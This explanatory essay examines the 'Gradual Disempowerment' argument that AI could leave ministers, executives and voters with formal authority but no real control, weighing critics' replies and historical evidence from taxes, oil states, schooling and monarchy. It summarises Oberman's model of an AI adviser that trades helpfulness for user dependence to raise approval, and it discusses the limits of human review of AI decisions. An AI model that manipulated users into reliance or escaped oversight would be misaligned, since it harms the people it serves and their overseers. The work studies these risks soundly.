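# The "Gradual Disempowerment" argument that people in authority will become figureheads for AI decisions

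## What the paper says about officials, voters and executives

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states through many small handovers to artificial intelligence (AI), with no seizure of power. Those who take the danger seriously expect most offices and procedures to survive it. Suppose a minister signs a law that AI systems proposed and drafted and will apply to individual cases. The law has no effect without her signature, and voters can still dismiss her government at the next election. She has kept her formal authority, the recognised right to decide, but she may have lost effective control, the practical ability to determine what her ministry decides and does.

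Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud released *Gradual Disempowerment* in January 2025. The paper gave the idea its name and set out the case for it at length. A shorter version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, appeared that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) as a position paper, a format for arguing a view rather than reporting results. The long version contains no experiments either. Its argument rests on incentives and historical parallels, and its one graph, of wages under automation, comes from a deliberately simplified model.

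### The argument

The argument has six steps and starts from societal systems, Kulveit and colleagues' term for large structures, such as an economy, a culture or a state, that people influence and that shape their lives in turn. In AI research, "alignment" usually describes whether an AI system does what its developers or users want. Kulveit and colleagues also apply the word to societal systems, so an economy is aligned to the degree that it satisfies what humans want, individually or collectively. They hold that societal systems are fairly well aligned at present. They do not claim that any economy satisfies human wants completely or that the result is just, and they stress that nothing guarantees this alignment.

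The second step explains why the alignment has lasted. Explicit alignment is people steering societal systems on purpose, by voting, striking, boycotting a company or choosing what to buy. Implicit alignment comes from the systems' need for human work and cooperation. "Gradual Disempowerment" illustrates the implicit kind with coffee. A consumer in a rich region can reliably buy a cup because farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas keep a long chain of production going, most of them out of self-interest and without having to care about her. The coffee reaches her because she has money, which she has mainly because she can do work that somebody will pay for. If AI did that work instead, the coffee might still exist, but the main reason for bringing it to her would be gone.

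Third, both kinds of alignment therefore weaken once AI replaces human labour and thought. Strikers have little leverage when their employer does not need them, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to please its citizens. Fourth, where a societal system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans do. Fifth, trouble in one system spreads to the others, since companies can use money to gain political influence and use that influence to make more money. In the sixth step, disempowerment, humans can no longer meaningfully command resources or affect outcomes, and in the worst case they cannot keep themselves alive.

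Societal systems could drift away from what people want even if every AI system followed its instructions. The argument depends most on its second step, which is hard to test. "Gradual Disempowerment" concedes that implicit alignment is difficult to notice "because we have never seen its absence", and for the same reason there is little direct evidence of its importance. The paper relies on partial cases such as rentier states, which live mainly on outside income like oil revenue and so depend less on taxing their citizens.

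Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people live well, perhaps better than today, but their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they lose even the ability to secure basic needs or freedoms. Both differ from power concentration, in which a few people gain control at the expense of the rest. Kulveit and colleagues think earlier debate focused on power concentration and neglected the possibility that humans as a whole would lose power to AI systems.

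### Politicians, voters and officials

"Gradual Disempowerment" makes the claim about people in authority most directly in section 4.3.2, on relative disempowerment in states. Nearly every sentence there contains a hedge such as "may" or "might". The section describes a state that appears to work well, with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. Politicians "ostensibly make the decisions", but they increasingly turn to AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Humans "nominally maintain sovereignty" while AI systems do much of the work of putting the law into practice. The section ends with a possible future in which people still vote, but high-level decisions are "disconnected from citizens and even politicians".

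Taking advice does not by itself make a politician powerless. In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *David Duvenaud on why 'aligned AI' would still kill democracy* (recorded August 2025, released January 2026), Duvenaud acknowledged that good politicians already rely heavily on human advisers, and said that those who use AI will probably represent their voters better, at least for a while. The paper's scenario is worse than a well-advised government because AI advice is harder to check. A parliament can question a human official and hold him to account, but an AI system's reasoning may be too complex for people to review, and the review may itself depend on more AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* says that oversight boards could stay in place and still struggle to control the systems that carry out policy.

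Voters lose influence in two ways. They still elect politicians, but those politicians decide less. The state also risks less by ignoring voters, because it needs their taxes and labour less and can predict and prevent protests. Kulveit and colleagues expect public consultations and demonstrations to lose force for this reason, and they expect the state to face fewer consequences for rolling back civil liberties. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud predicted that every candidate in such a state will talk about protecting jobs or keeping humans "in the loop", but none will have a workable way to slow automation, and voters will be frustrated at each election. He compared this with nuclear weapons, saying that nobody ever held a referendum on them.

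The paper describes lower-level officials who use judgement in applying the letter of the law, and police and soldiers who can question or refuse an order. AI would replace many of these people outright rather than keep them in post to sign things. Their departure would still matter to the minister, because she would have few experienced staff left who could tell her what a draft omits. In the harsher scenario of section 4.3.3, absolute disempowerment, the minister may lose her own role too. States might come to treat human decisions as a source of error or delay, bypass them, or exclude people from some critical processes by explicit policy.

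### Firms and their executives

The paper gives much less detail on business. Sections 2.3 and 2.4 cover firms, markets and consumers, but no passage describes a chief executive or board of directors making a decision. Kulveit and colleagues note that companies have already delegated a small share of choices to algorithms, in product recommendation, trading and logistics. They expect AI systems to take on more decisions about hiring, investment and suppliers, and companies that keep strict human oversight to fall behind those "willing to cede substantial control to AI systems". Even companies that try to supervise AI labour closely may fail, because the work will be too fast, too large in scale and too complex for people to follow. One measure they propose for tracking disempowerment is the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems.

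A reader could infer from this material that the claim about politicians also applies to executives, but that inference overlooks a difference between them. A minister's authority comes from public law, whereas a company's owners can often reorganise it as they like, so a firm may have less reason to keep a powerless human at the top. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a later report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, provides some of the missing detail by describing how the leading AI developers are delegating their research and development to in-house AI agents. It includes high-level decisions among the functions being handed over, such as whether a model is safe and whether to deploy it. The report defines the end point as having no human in the loop. That goes further than a chief executive who approves whatever the agents recommend,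 although someone would presumably still have to be legally responsible for the company.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) credits earlier work for parts of this picture. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) imagined investors who "own" shares in ever more profitable companies while their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have had an impact, and leaders who discover one day that "despite their nominal authority" they do not control their armies and bureaucracies. *TASRA*, a taxonomy of large-scale AI risks by Critch and Russell (2023), covers executives in more detail than the 2025 paper. In it, managers adopt software that recommends business decisions, then let it direct their staff, until it has replaced some chief executives too. Eventually the "concerned and overwhelmed" board members of fully automated companies cannot tell whether those companies still serve humanity.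 In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasted a single decisive catastrophe with smaller harms that accumulate past a threshold. Kulveit and colleagues add an account of how losses in the economy, culture and the state would worsen one another. They argue that relying on one of the three to fix trouble in another can simply move the burden. For instance, if a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, it repairs the economic loss but leaves citizens dependent on a state that no longer depends on them. Similarly, the minister with the unread law might turn to voters and businesses for help, but they could be losing their own influence at the same time.

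### Figureheads and ordinary delegation

The words "figurehead" and "rubber-stamp" do not appear in the paper or its appendix. Duvenaud used "figurehead" in the 80,000 Hours interview, when Wiblin asked why people would not stay powerful as long as they owned the AI systems. He replied that kings had once owned everything and had still ended up in a "figurehead role" with little room to manoeuvre, and he compared the future owners of a machine economy to a "useless head of state". He used different terms for politicians, saying they would let themselves be "puppeted" or become "passthroughs" for systems like ChatGPT.

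The term "rubber-stamp" comes from Kulveit's written reply to the researcher Tom Davidson, who saw little harm in politicians relying on well-aligned AI systems. Kulveit answered that the outcome depends on whom the systems are aligned to. If they serve the government and the state in general, no person in government holds real power and the humans "will just rubber-stamp". If they serve a particular person, such as the president of the United States, the republic becomes a personal dictatorship. This second case is power concentration, and the person in charge is not a figurehead.

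Duvenaud does not put figureheads at the centre of the argument. When Wiblin asked whether humans would eventually cede political control to AI completely, he said yes, but called it "not the headline story". He thinks how people fare depends on whether the state needs them. He would be very scared of a human dictator who could do without them, but not very scared of a machine government to which humans were still indispensable. Either the figurehead claim or the claim about implicit alignment could therefore be true without the other. For example, ministers could be in full command of a country whose citizens have no leverage.

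The claim also requires a distinction between a figurehead and someone who merely delegates. A figurehead holds an office but can no longer change, refuse or reverse the decisions made in its name without unacceptable consequences. The frequency with which office-holders intervene is a poor guide to whether they are figureheads. A minister who signs ninety-nine drafts unread, but sends back the hundredth and gets a different law, is delegating. Another minister may read every page and still be a figurehead if the ministry cannot function without the AI system and nobody is left who could write an alternative. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) makes much the same distinction. In its account, people routinely delegate while keeping ways to change the objectives and the rules, and the danger begins when they have no realistic way to regain their influence.

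Rubber-stamping, which is approval without the time, knowledge or freedom to reject, lies between the two. An official may rubber-stamp for years out of convenience and still be able to stop, but that ability can fade. As *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) points out, checking an AI-written legal brief means repeating the mental work that went into it, and an official who has given up that work may eventually be unable to do it.

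Duvenaud's standard for an acceptable future is looser than requiring that people have the power to reverse decisions. He thinks a good outcome probably involves handing over most decisions, provided that people, if asked, would on reflection approve of how things were run. People who approved but had no power to change anything would meet that standard, though their leaders would still be figureheads under the stricter definition. A minister can nearly always legally refuse to sign. Whether she is a figurehead depends on how much refusing would harm her and her country, through delay, worse services or falling behind rivals.

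## Why decisions would move to AI while the offices remain

Whether office-holders become figureheads depends on how much they lose by overruling AI, and Kulveit and colleagues expect those losses to grow. The pressures to defer to AI differ for politicians, executives and voters.

### Politicians and officials

A state that relies on human staff for defence or economic planning may fall behind a rival that uses AI. AI systems can process more information than civil servants, apply policy more consistently and cost less in the long run. They may also be more obedient. "Gradual Disempowerment" notes that if a government manages to control AI systems, they do not build independent power bases, take bribes or defy orders out of conviction. A minister frustrated by obstructive officials might therefore welcome AI replacements.

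A minister could begin by asking an AI system for advice, which she would be free to ignore. If the advice proved good, she would have little reason to stop the same system from drafting legislation. Laws written by AI might become so complex that officials would need AI to interpret them, and AI could then apply them to individual cases. If the minister wanted to check the results, she would face thousands of decisions made under rules she could not easily read, so she would probably use another AI system to review them. She would still have all her legal powers, but using them would take far more work.

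A hypothetical official who works 40 hours a week and needs 10 minutes to review each decision can review 240 a week. If an AI system makes 24,000 decisions in that week, she can review 1% of them. If she has to approve every one, she has six seconds for each.

Her attention is limited, but she may still be in control. If she picks her 240 files at random and 1% of decisions are faulty, she has about a 91% chance of drawing at least one faulty file. She can also set the rules that the system must follow, and reverse a whole class of decisions when she finds a mistake. Heads of large agencies staffed by people already work much like this. But sampling fails if she cannot recognise a fault in ten minutes, and it is poor at catching rare disasters, since a single terrible decision among the 24,000 has only a 1% chance of being in her sample. Her power to reverse decisions also depends on somebody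 being able to do the work differently.

### Executives

In business, the pressure to hand decisions to AI comes from competitors. Suppose two firms use equally good AI systems to set prices and choose suppliers, but one of them waits a day for a manager's approval. If the manager rarely improves on the AI's choice, her firm acts a day later than its competitor and gains little from the wait. Firms can also copy an AI system for the cost of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Kulveit and colleagues add that firms will stop training people for work they expect to automate soon. A company that later wanted to return decisions to humans might find few who could make them.

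The law could require human approval everywhere, so that careful firms would not lose to careless ones. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, doubts this would work. Countries would be tempted to undercut one another, and some people would agree to act as "a sock puppet" for an AI system. Even an honest reviewer might know that she could not improve on the AI's decisions, and that arguing with it or slowing it down would probably get her replaced.

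This reasoning is strongest where speed matters and human review adds little. Where a bad decision can bring lawsuits or ruin, a firm that takes time for human review may do better. Competition also gives owners a reason to stop supervising their AI systems, but no obvious reason to give up the profits. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson argues that he could compete by letting his AI systems earn as much as possible without oversight, and still keep the money. The economist Tyler Cowen expects "checks and balances forever" among AI systems controlled by different people, because he sees no reason for the systems to collude against humans. Mowshowitz replied that the argument doesn't require collusion. In his view, competition between AI systems forces each owner to give up control, and many of the systems will end up acting for themselves.

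### Voters

Voters have leverage because the state needs them for its police and army, as well as for taxes and labour. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government cannot badly harm the population from which it recruits its forces, since those forces could overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Automated forces would weaken that restraint and replace soldiers who might refuse an order. Mowshowitz thinks the link between taxes and representation matters less than they suggest. He thinks ordinary people's influence rests mainly on what they could do if pushed too far, including rebelling or not being there to do the work.

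AI could also change what voters want. Kulveit and colleagues describe culture as ideas and practices that have so far needed people to survive, so those that ruined the people who held them tended to die out. If AI systems provide most news, entertainment and companionship, harmful ideas could survive more easily. People would still vote freely, but AI-made culture would have shaped their preferences.

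Davidson answered that people with money will decide which culture succeeds. He expected people harmed by AI content to do visibly badly, and others to copy those who flourish. In a comment on Davidson's post, Kulveit objected that this treats tastes as fixed, when culture largely forms them. As an example, he said that anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan with almost no economic power influence right-wing discussion on American Twitter and even Elon Musk's views. Davidson replied that humans would still own the AI systems that make culture. Ownership may offer little protection if the owners are companies competing for attention. Neither gave measurements of how much AI-made content changes what people want.

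### Why one system may not rescue another

Kulveit and colleagues think people who lose influence in one part of society can't count on recovering it through another, because power in the economy, culture or the state can be used to weaken people's influence in the other two as well as to restore it. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape both government policy and public attitudes. The incentives to adopt AI would also affect all three at once, so people couldn't rely on any one of them to repair the others.

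The main example in "Gradual Disempowerment" is redistribution, where paying citizens an income from taxes on AI profits makes them dependent on the state. A government funded by its citizens' taxes has reason to keep them productive and cooperative, but one that pays them an income could threaten to stop. Using the state to protect people from harmful AI-made culture carries a similar risk, since it gives the government more control over what citizens hear. If voters had more power over the state, AI-made culture could influence it more by changing what they want.

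To avoid permanent dependence on state payments, Davidson proposed that the state give everyone money from AI taxes and legally require them to invest it and spend only the returns. Kulveit's general answer to such schemes is that property rights are only as secure as the state that enforces them. Davidson replied that this is already true. A commenter writing on Kulveit's behalf said that losing property would become more dangerous, because people who lose their savings today can still work, but a pensioner who loses a pension may starve.

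Davidson also asked why three systems that start out serving people fairly well would not help keep one another that way. Kulveit and colleagues show how trouble could spread, but they do not estimate when harmful feedback would outweigh helpful feedback.

### An adviser whose influence grows

So far the argument has assumed that people rely on AI because it is useful. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, modelled an AI adviser that can gain from making people rely on it. The adviser can only talk, and the person is always free to ignore it. In each round, the person follows the advice with probability ε and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. This reliance changes from round to round:

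next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here δ is the rate at which reliance fades, and η measures how strongly the adviser's latest message builds it. The adviser's reward is the user's approval, and by assumption a more reliant user approves more readily. In each round the adviser can give its most helpful answer, which builds no reliance, or a slightly less helpful one that does. Building reliance therefore lowers approval now but raises it slightly in every later round.

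The main result is that the same adviser with the same reward may or may not build dependence, depending on how much future approval counts and how long the relationship lasts. In Oberman's worked example, a dependence-building message lowers approval by 0.1 units. If the person starts with no reliance, the message adds 0.01 units to each later round, and the adviser values each round 5% less than the one before. In a session of 15 rounds, the later gains from the first such message are worth about 0.097 units, slightly less than the initial loss. With 16 rounds they are worth about 0.102 units, so the adviser benefits from building dependence. If sessions had no limit and reliance never faded, the same formulas imply that the adviser would build dependence for 64 rounds and then stop, with the person following its advice about 47% of the time.

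The result implies that a check at launch cannot limit the eventual loss of control, because reliance grows afterwards. A fixed ceiling on the adviser's influence limits how much control the person can lose through reliance, and resetting the relationship often enough removes the incentive to build reliance. Neither measure undoes the effects of advice the person has already followed. Oberman also notes that the people who enforce a ceiling in an institution would use AI themselves.

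Oberman calls the equation for reliance "deliberately a caricature". The model covers a single relationship, holds the person's wants constant and leaves out the skills that people lose through disuse. It also assumes that people who don't follow the advice make no use of it. A real minister could learn from an AI system's reasoning and still choose something else, or consult rival advisers. The model's assumptions imply that an adviser with no power to act can come to direct much of a person's behaviour, but the model includes no data on whether real advisers and users fit those assumptions.

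### Whom government AI would serve

Davidson accepts much of the argument as it applies to ordinary citizens, who could lose influence once states and firms no longer need their labour, but he does not see why leaders would lose it too. If AI systems are aligned with their users, heads of government and of AI companies can ask for truthful warnings and order the systems to protect the leaders' position. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, so few people would need to agree on restraint. He therefore expects power to become concentrated. He guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

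Kulveit doubts that formal power will continue to give people real power. He rejects the idea that a few dozen people control a state or large corporation, and thinks the person nominally in charge is often closer to a servant of the institution. He expects an institution's AI systems to serve its interests too. He therefore sees a dilemma between government AI that serves the state, leaving humans to rubber-stamp its decisions, and government AI that serves particular leaders, which would be a move to personal rule. He expects both the American state and its citizens to fight that move.

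In reply, Davidson asked what would make government AI bypass officials to serve the state, and why officials would not foresee this and change its goals. He added that if the AI did serve the state, it should pursue the state's formal goals, such as protecting its people. His question shows that the dilemma leaves out shared control. Modern governments divide power among ministers, legislatures and courts, and a law could divide the right to instruct government AI in the same way. If those bodies still understood the system well enough to change its instructions, and could do so without unacceptable harm, they would not be figureheads. Kulveit would have to show why they would lose that ability.

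Another co-author suggested that leaders might knowingly accept a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for a hundred years and their AI then takes over. Each leader who accepted would put pressure on the others to do the same. Davidson gave a different reason when he tried to build the best case against his own view. Companies might sell AI that flatters its users, because users prefer it, and governments might want AI that justifies their rivalries, so leaders would get no warning. He found this more convincing than he had expected but still thought it unlikely to cause a disaster, partly because company staff would have strong reasons to want truthful AI for themselves.

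### Would aligned AI be enough?

Readers raised a similar objection when the paper's authors presented it on the online forum LessWrong. One argued that the problem would largely disappear if developers could align each AI system with its user at little extra cost. People would ask their AI systems which arrangements would disempower them, and choose different arrangements. Shareholders, board members and officials would do this out of self-interest, even without coordinating. One author conceded that the paper had not directly addressed this objection.

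The authors first answered that good advice does not remove the need to coordinate. Every company in a race may know that all would be better off slowing down, yet each may still lose by slowing down alone. Much therefore depends on how hard it is to reach and enforce an agreement. One author imagined a government whose factions compete to rewrite the goals of its AI system. The system receives muddled instructions, never achieves international cooperation, and helps some part of the existing power structure grow while everyone else permanently loses influence.

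Their other answer was that AI advisers may be restricted. An AI system might warn its user that only a massive reform of government could prevent disempowerment, then decline to help bring it about because doing so would be illegal and overseers aligned with the government were watching. The objection assumes an adviser that is fully aligned with its user, and this one is honest but not fully aligned, so the objector could reject the example. Still, the example shows that the assumption is demanding, since companies and governments may refuse to allow advisers that serve only their users. Users can also ignore even a perfect adviser. One of the authors asked Davidson why political leaders so regularly appoint or listen to bad advisers now.

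### Resistance and interruption

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technical progress and a largely passive public. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out how people might interpret what is happening, organise and fight back. His examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811–12, and recent strikes over AI in the creative industries. He thinks the skilled professionals whose jobs AI now threatens may be better placed to organise than earlier workers were. He also doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", because the United States, China and the European Union have very different institutions and will adopt AI at different speeds.

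Jedlička admits that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and he offers his historical cases as guides to thinking rather than predictions. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-equipped security forces to prevent revolt. But until a state has automated its forces, strikers and protesters would still have leverage, and their resistance could change the course of events. Differences between countries might also preserve human decision-making in some places, although Kulveit and colleagues expect slower countries to catch up, partly because of rivalry between states.

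Davidson likewise thinks a gradual change would give people time to understand it and respond, with AI to help them. Mowshowitz is less hopeful, because "gradual" may mean only a few years. He also thinks stopping everyone from using a powerful AI system would be much harder than preventing its development.

### Whether handing over decisions would be bad

Some critics question whether people should resist handing decisions to AI at all. Davidson argues that humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that keeping control from better-motivated and more capable AI could be "a grave mistake". He compares leaving decisions to humans in such a world to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. He cares more about whether decisions are good for people and match what they would have wanted than about who makes them.

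AI companies argued publicly over the same question in November 2026. Axios reported on a debate about whether humans should willingly step aside for a "utopia ruled by god in a box" (Mills, 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*). According to Newsweek, the Axios report described some people at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, as believing that sufficiently advanced AI could eventually take over some decision-making (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned against a "handover" of society or a loss of "agency and control" (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*).

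Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should never trade self-determination for efficiency or security. He also accused rival AI leaders of "vibes-based" positioning, as Mills reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026). The Straits Times noted that he did not address his earlier remarks on the subject.

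Amodei distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a task. Castro observed that the industry finds it increasingly hard to separate the two, and the example of the minister suggests why. Advising her, drafting a bill, interpreting it and applying it to a case can each be treated as a task, but together they make up much of the work of government. A ministry could approve the use of AI for each one separately without anyone deciding that AI should govern.

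## What the historical evidence shows

Kulveit and colleagues present no new data on officials or executives. Their account of the state relies on existing scholarship about armies, taxes, oil and schools, and two of them compared future leaders with kings in later discussions. Most of the scholarship concerns how rulers treat people they need. Only the comparison with kings bears directly on whether rulers can lose control while keeping their offices.

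### Armies, taxes and political rights

States have long depended on their citizens for labour, taxes and military service. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historical sociologist Charles Tilly for the claim that this dependence helped make governments more inclusive and responsive. In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), Tilly compared how states across Europe developed over about a thousand years. Rulers preparing for war needed soldiers, supplies and money, but their subjects could hide what they had, resist or revolt. Rulers therefore often had to bargain, and over time they conceded representative assemblies and legal rights. They had to bargain more widely once they replaced mercenaries with armies drawn from their own populations.

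Tilly compared the histories of different states, so he did not estimate how much taxes and armies contributed to political rights. He found that rulers in trading regions such as the Netherlands depended on merchants and made deals with them, while Russia's rulers relied more on force. Russian serfs grew the food and filled the army, yet they had few rights for centuries. Serfs and enslaved people were needed, which counts against Duvenaud's claim in the 80,000 Hours interview that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". Whether people could withhold what the ruler wanted seems to have mattered more.

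Critics have called Tilly's account Eurocentric and denied that war automatically strengthens states. Hui replies in *How Tilly's State Formation Paradigm is Revolutionizing the Study of Chinese Statemaking* that Tilly was describing causal mechanisms, not proposing a universal law. That is a fair defence, but it limits what Kulveit and colleagues can take from him. Bargaining over taxes may have helped create parliaments, but they may no longer depend on it, since courts, parties and voters' expectations now protect them as well. The argument about AI needs evidence of what happens when a state stops needing its people's money. Tilly touched on this in his last chapter, observing that many post-war military regimes got arms and revenue from abroad and so had less reason to bargain at home.

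### Oil money

Oil states provide a fuller test. In *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, Beblawi (1987) defined a rentier state by four features. Rent, meaning income from owning a resource rather than from work, dominates the economy; most of it comes from abroad; only a few people help generate it; and the government is its main recipient. In the Arab oil states he described, oil provided more than 90% of government revenue and at least 95% of exports, but employed no more than 2 to 3% of the workforce.

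These governments collected almost no taxes and gave money away instead. In the early 1950s, Kuwait's ruler, Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim, began buying land from notable families for far more than its market value. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates later did the same. Nearly every citizen who wanted a government job could get one, and public services were adequate or sometimes excellent. Beblawi thought that citizens who paid virtually no tax were "far less demanding in terms of political participation".

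Beblawi's essay describes a group of similar countries in one region and doesn't systematically compare them with states without oil. The Gulf monarchies might have been undemocratic without oil, and Beblawi noted that their tribal traditions of buying loyalty were older than the oil money.

Later researchers tested the idea statistically and reached conflicting conclusions. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), by the political scientist Michael Ross, used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that countries more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, including outside the Middle East. Ross estimated that dependence as heavy as Kuwait's or Nigeria's lowered a country's score by about 1.5 points on a 0-to-10 democracy scale.

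Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that oil-dependent countries may differ from others in lasting ways that also affect their politics. They compared countries with their own pasts, using records from 1800 to 2006 where available. They found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not make countries more authoritarian, and in many of their tests it went with more democracy. In 2014 Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied that such long records mix two eras. Before the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil, and the money reached rulers only after governments took control of the industry. After accounting for that change, Ross and Andersen found that oil had made transitions to democracy less likely in recent decades.

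The reply fits the rentier theory, which is about money that reaches the government. But oil helping a dictatorship survive is different from oil causing a democracy to decay. Norway was already a democracy when it began producing oil, and it has remained one. Kulveit and colleagues worry about established democracies as well as autocracies, and the oil evidence is weaker for established democracies.

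The evidence from rentier states is even weaker on figureheads, because rulers in the Gulf kept control. A prince who ran a ministry could expect to draw on its budget, and the ruling families handed out contracts as favours. These men had more freedom to decide because their money did not depend on taxpayers. Rentier states may therefore show what happens to voters when the state no longer needs their taxes, but they are a poor model for a minister who signs what an AI system has written. If AI profits replaced taxes in the same way, the more likely result would be a concentration of power.

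Beblawi describes one arrangement in which citizens resembled figureheads, though Kulveit and colleagues do not mention it. Gulf laws reserved many trades and professions for citizens, who were too few or lacked the skills to fill them. A citizen could act as a *kafil*, or sponsor, lending his name to a foreigner's business for a share of the proceeds. The law kept a citizen formally in charge of a business he did not have to run. A rule that a human must approve every AI decision could produce similar sponsors, paid for their signatures. However, the kafil may have had the power to refuse sponsorship, because the foreigner could not trade without him. An official who depends on the AI system could not easily refuse to approve its decisions.

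### Why states built schools

Kulveit and colleagues describe universal public education as one of the "necessary responses to the state's dependence on its citizenry". They say states needed educated workers to compete economically and motivated soldiers to fight. One of their sources, the political scientist Agustina Paglayan's 2022 article *Education or Indoctrination?*, gives a rather different explanation. Paglayan argues that rulers in Europe and Latin America expanded primary schooling after violent uprisings because they wanted to teach the next generation to obey.

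Paglayan assembled primary school enrolment figures for 40 countries from 1828 to 2015 and compared countries that had fought a civil war with countries that had not, before and after the fighting. In the 12 countries where a civil war took place under a nondemocratic government, average enrolment was 20% before the war. She estimates that within 20 years the war had raised enrolment by 11.2 percentage points. She warns that other upheavals at the same time could explain part of the rise.

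To examine motives, Paglayan turned to Chile, where rebels from the mining province of Atacama nearly overwhelmed the government in 1859. President Manuel Montt had barely mentioned primary schools in his speeches to Congress before the war. A month after it ended, he blamed the disorder on the ignorance and "evil passions" of the masses and called a system of common schools the most urgent task before Congress. A national education law followed in 1860. The government then built most heavily in Atacama, and Paglayan estimates that the province would have had 26% fewer primary schools if it had not rebelled. Neighbouring Coquimbo also depended on mining but had been easily defeated, and it saw much less expansion, so the government was probably not trying to train better miners. The schools do not seem to have been a concession either, because the rebels had wanted the Church out of public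 affairs and the new curriculum required Christian doctrine.

Paglayan's evidence supports Kulveit and colleagues' view that rulers depended on people's obedience and spent money to secure it, but not the idea that rulers wanted a skilled workforce. Frederick II of Prussia, an early promoter of compulsory schooling, worried that village children who learned too much would run off to the cities to become clerks. Paglayan accepts that industrial plans explain schooling better in some later cases, including East Asia in the 1950s. This fits two examples Kulveit and colleagues give, South Korea and Taiwan, where they say investment in education helped bring about democracy two generations later. They may be right about those countries, but Paglayan's article is a weak source for the general claim.

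In a later book, Paglayan extended the argument to food riots and peasant revolts. According to Review of Democracy's *Is Education Always a Form of Dominance?* (2025), she found that internal conflict predicted changes in schooling more consistently than industrialisation, democratisation or foreign wars did. The United States fits this pattern less well. Education Next's *The Exceptionally Important Role of American Schools* points out that almost all white men there could vote by the 1830s, when the common school movement took off, and that the country never adopted a national curriculum. Paglayan thinks that rebellions in the 1780s and 1790s may have encouraged the first American school laws, but she offers this as an example to investigate.

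If rulers paid for schools because they feared revolt, a state whose AI-equipped police could prevent revolt might stop paying. That would strengthen the warning in "Gradual Disempowerment". A state could also keep its schools and use AI to teach obedience more effectively, and education spending would then be a poor measure of whether citizens had any influence. Paglayan studied why rulers built schools and left open whether the lessons made pupils obedient. Some pupils may have learned to read and used the skill against the government.

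### Kings and landowners

The comparison with kings comes from later discussions by Duvenaud and Kulveit, who co-wrote the paper. Duvenaud used it to argue that owning everything does not guarantee control. In his reply to Davidson, Kulveit gave the more precise example of Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which descends from bodies that have collected customs since about the 13th century. At first the king had a large say in what they charged and could spend what they raised. The authority still collects money in the king's name, but he now has almost no say in the rates or the spending.

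The modern British monarch is a figurehead. He must formally assent to every law, but no monarch has refused since 1708, and a king who tried to block a tax today would risk his throne. The monarchy shows that an office can survive for centuries after its holder has lost real control.

A commenter under Davidson's post objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded. James II defied it and was overthrown, and his successor accepted tighter limits. The American colonies broke away in a war over taxes, though Parliament had imposed them, and the French executed Louis XVI. The commenter argued that later British kings gave up their remaining powers peacefully because they had seen what happened to those who resisted. On this reading, the AI equivalent would be a violent takeover of some countries followed by the surrender of others, which is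 much closer to the sudden catastrophe that "Gradual Disempowerment" contrasts with its own scenario.

The objection weakens the comparison most as an explanation of why leaders lose power. The people who took power from kings wanted it, and they could withhold money that the crown needed. An AI system that only follows instructions has no such ambition. The comparison holds only if AI systems acquire aims of their own or some person or institution uses them to push leaders aside. Kulveit expects institutions to do this, but he did not show how the history of monarchy supports that expectation.

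One participant argued that medieval kings were never as powerful as they claimed, since the great landowners used them to settle disputes and could remove a king they disliked. If so, kings' formal authority exceeded their actual control long before the monarchy became ceremonial. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that human control over states is already weak in many ways. Anyone measuring a loss of control to AI would therefore need to know how much control ministers had beforehand.

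The commenter who stressed revolt also thought that some kings and aristocrats were sincerely persuaded to share power by reading writers such as Voltaire. AI-made culture might persuade people in the same way. But the French court tolerated Voltaire partly because no writer on its own side was as witty, whereas people who wanted humans to stay in charge could use AI to produce equally engaging material. The commenter guessed that even 1% of the AI systems making content might be enough to compete.

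For owners of companies and capital, the closest historical parallel is the English landed aristocracy. Kulveit and colleagues take it from Beren Millidge's 2025 essay *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, which argues that landowners lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite their strong initial position. Duvenaud added in the 80,000 Hours interview that the aristocrats had land and political connections and mostly knew the entrepreneurs, but largely missed out on the new wealth. He believed, with some hesitation, that they ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms while the country grew much richer. Some did well because they owned coalfields or land under growing cities.

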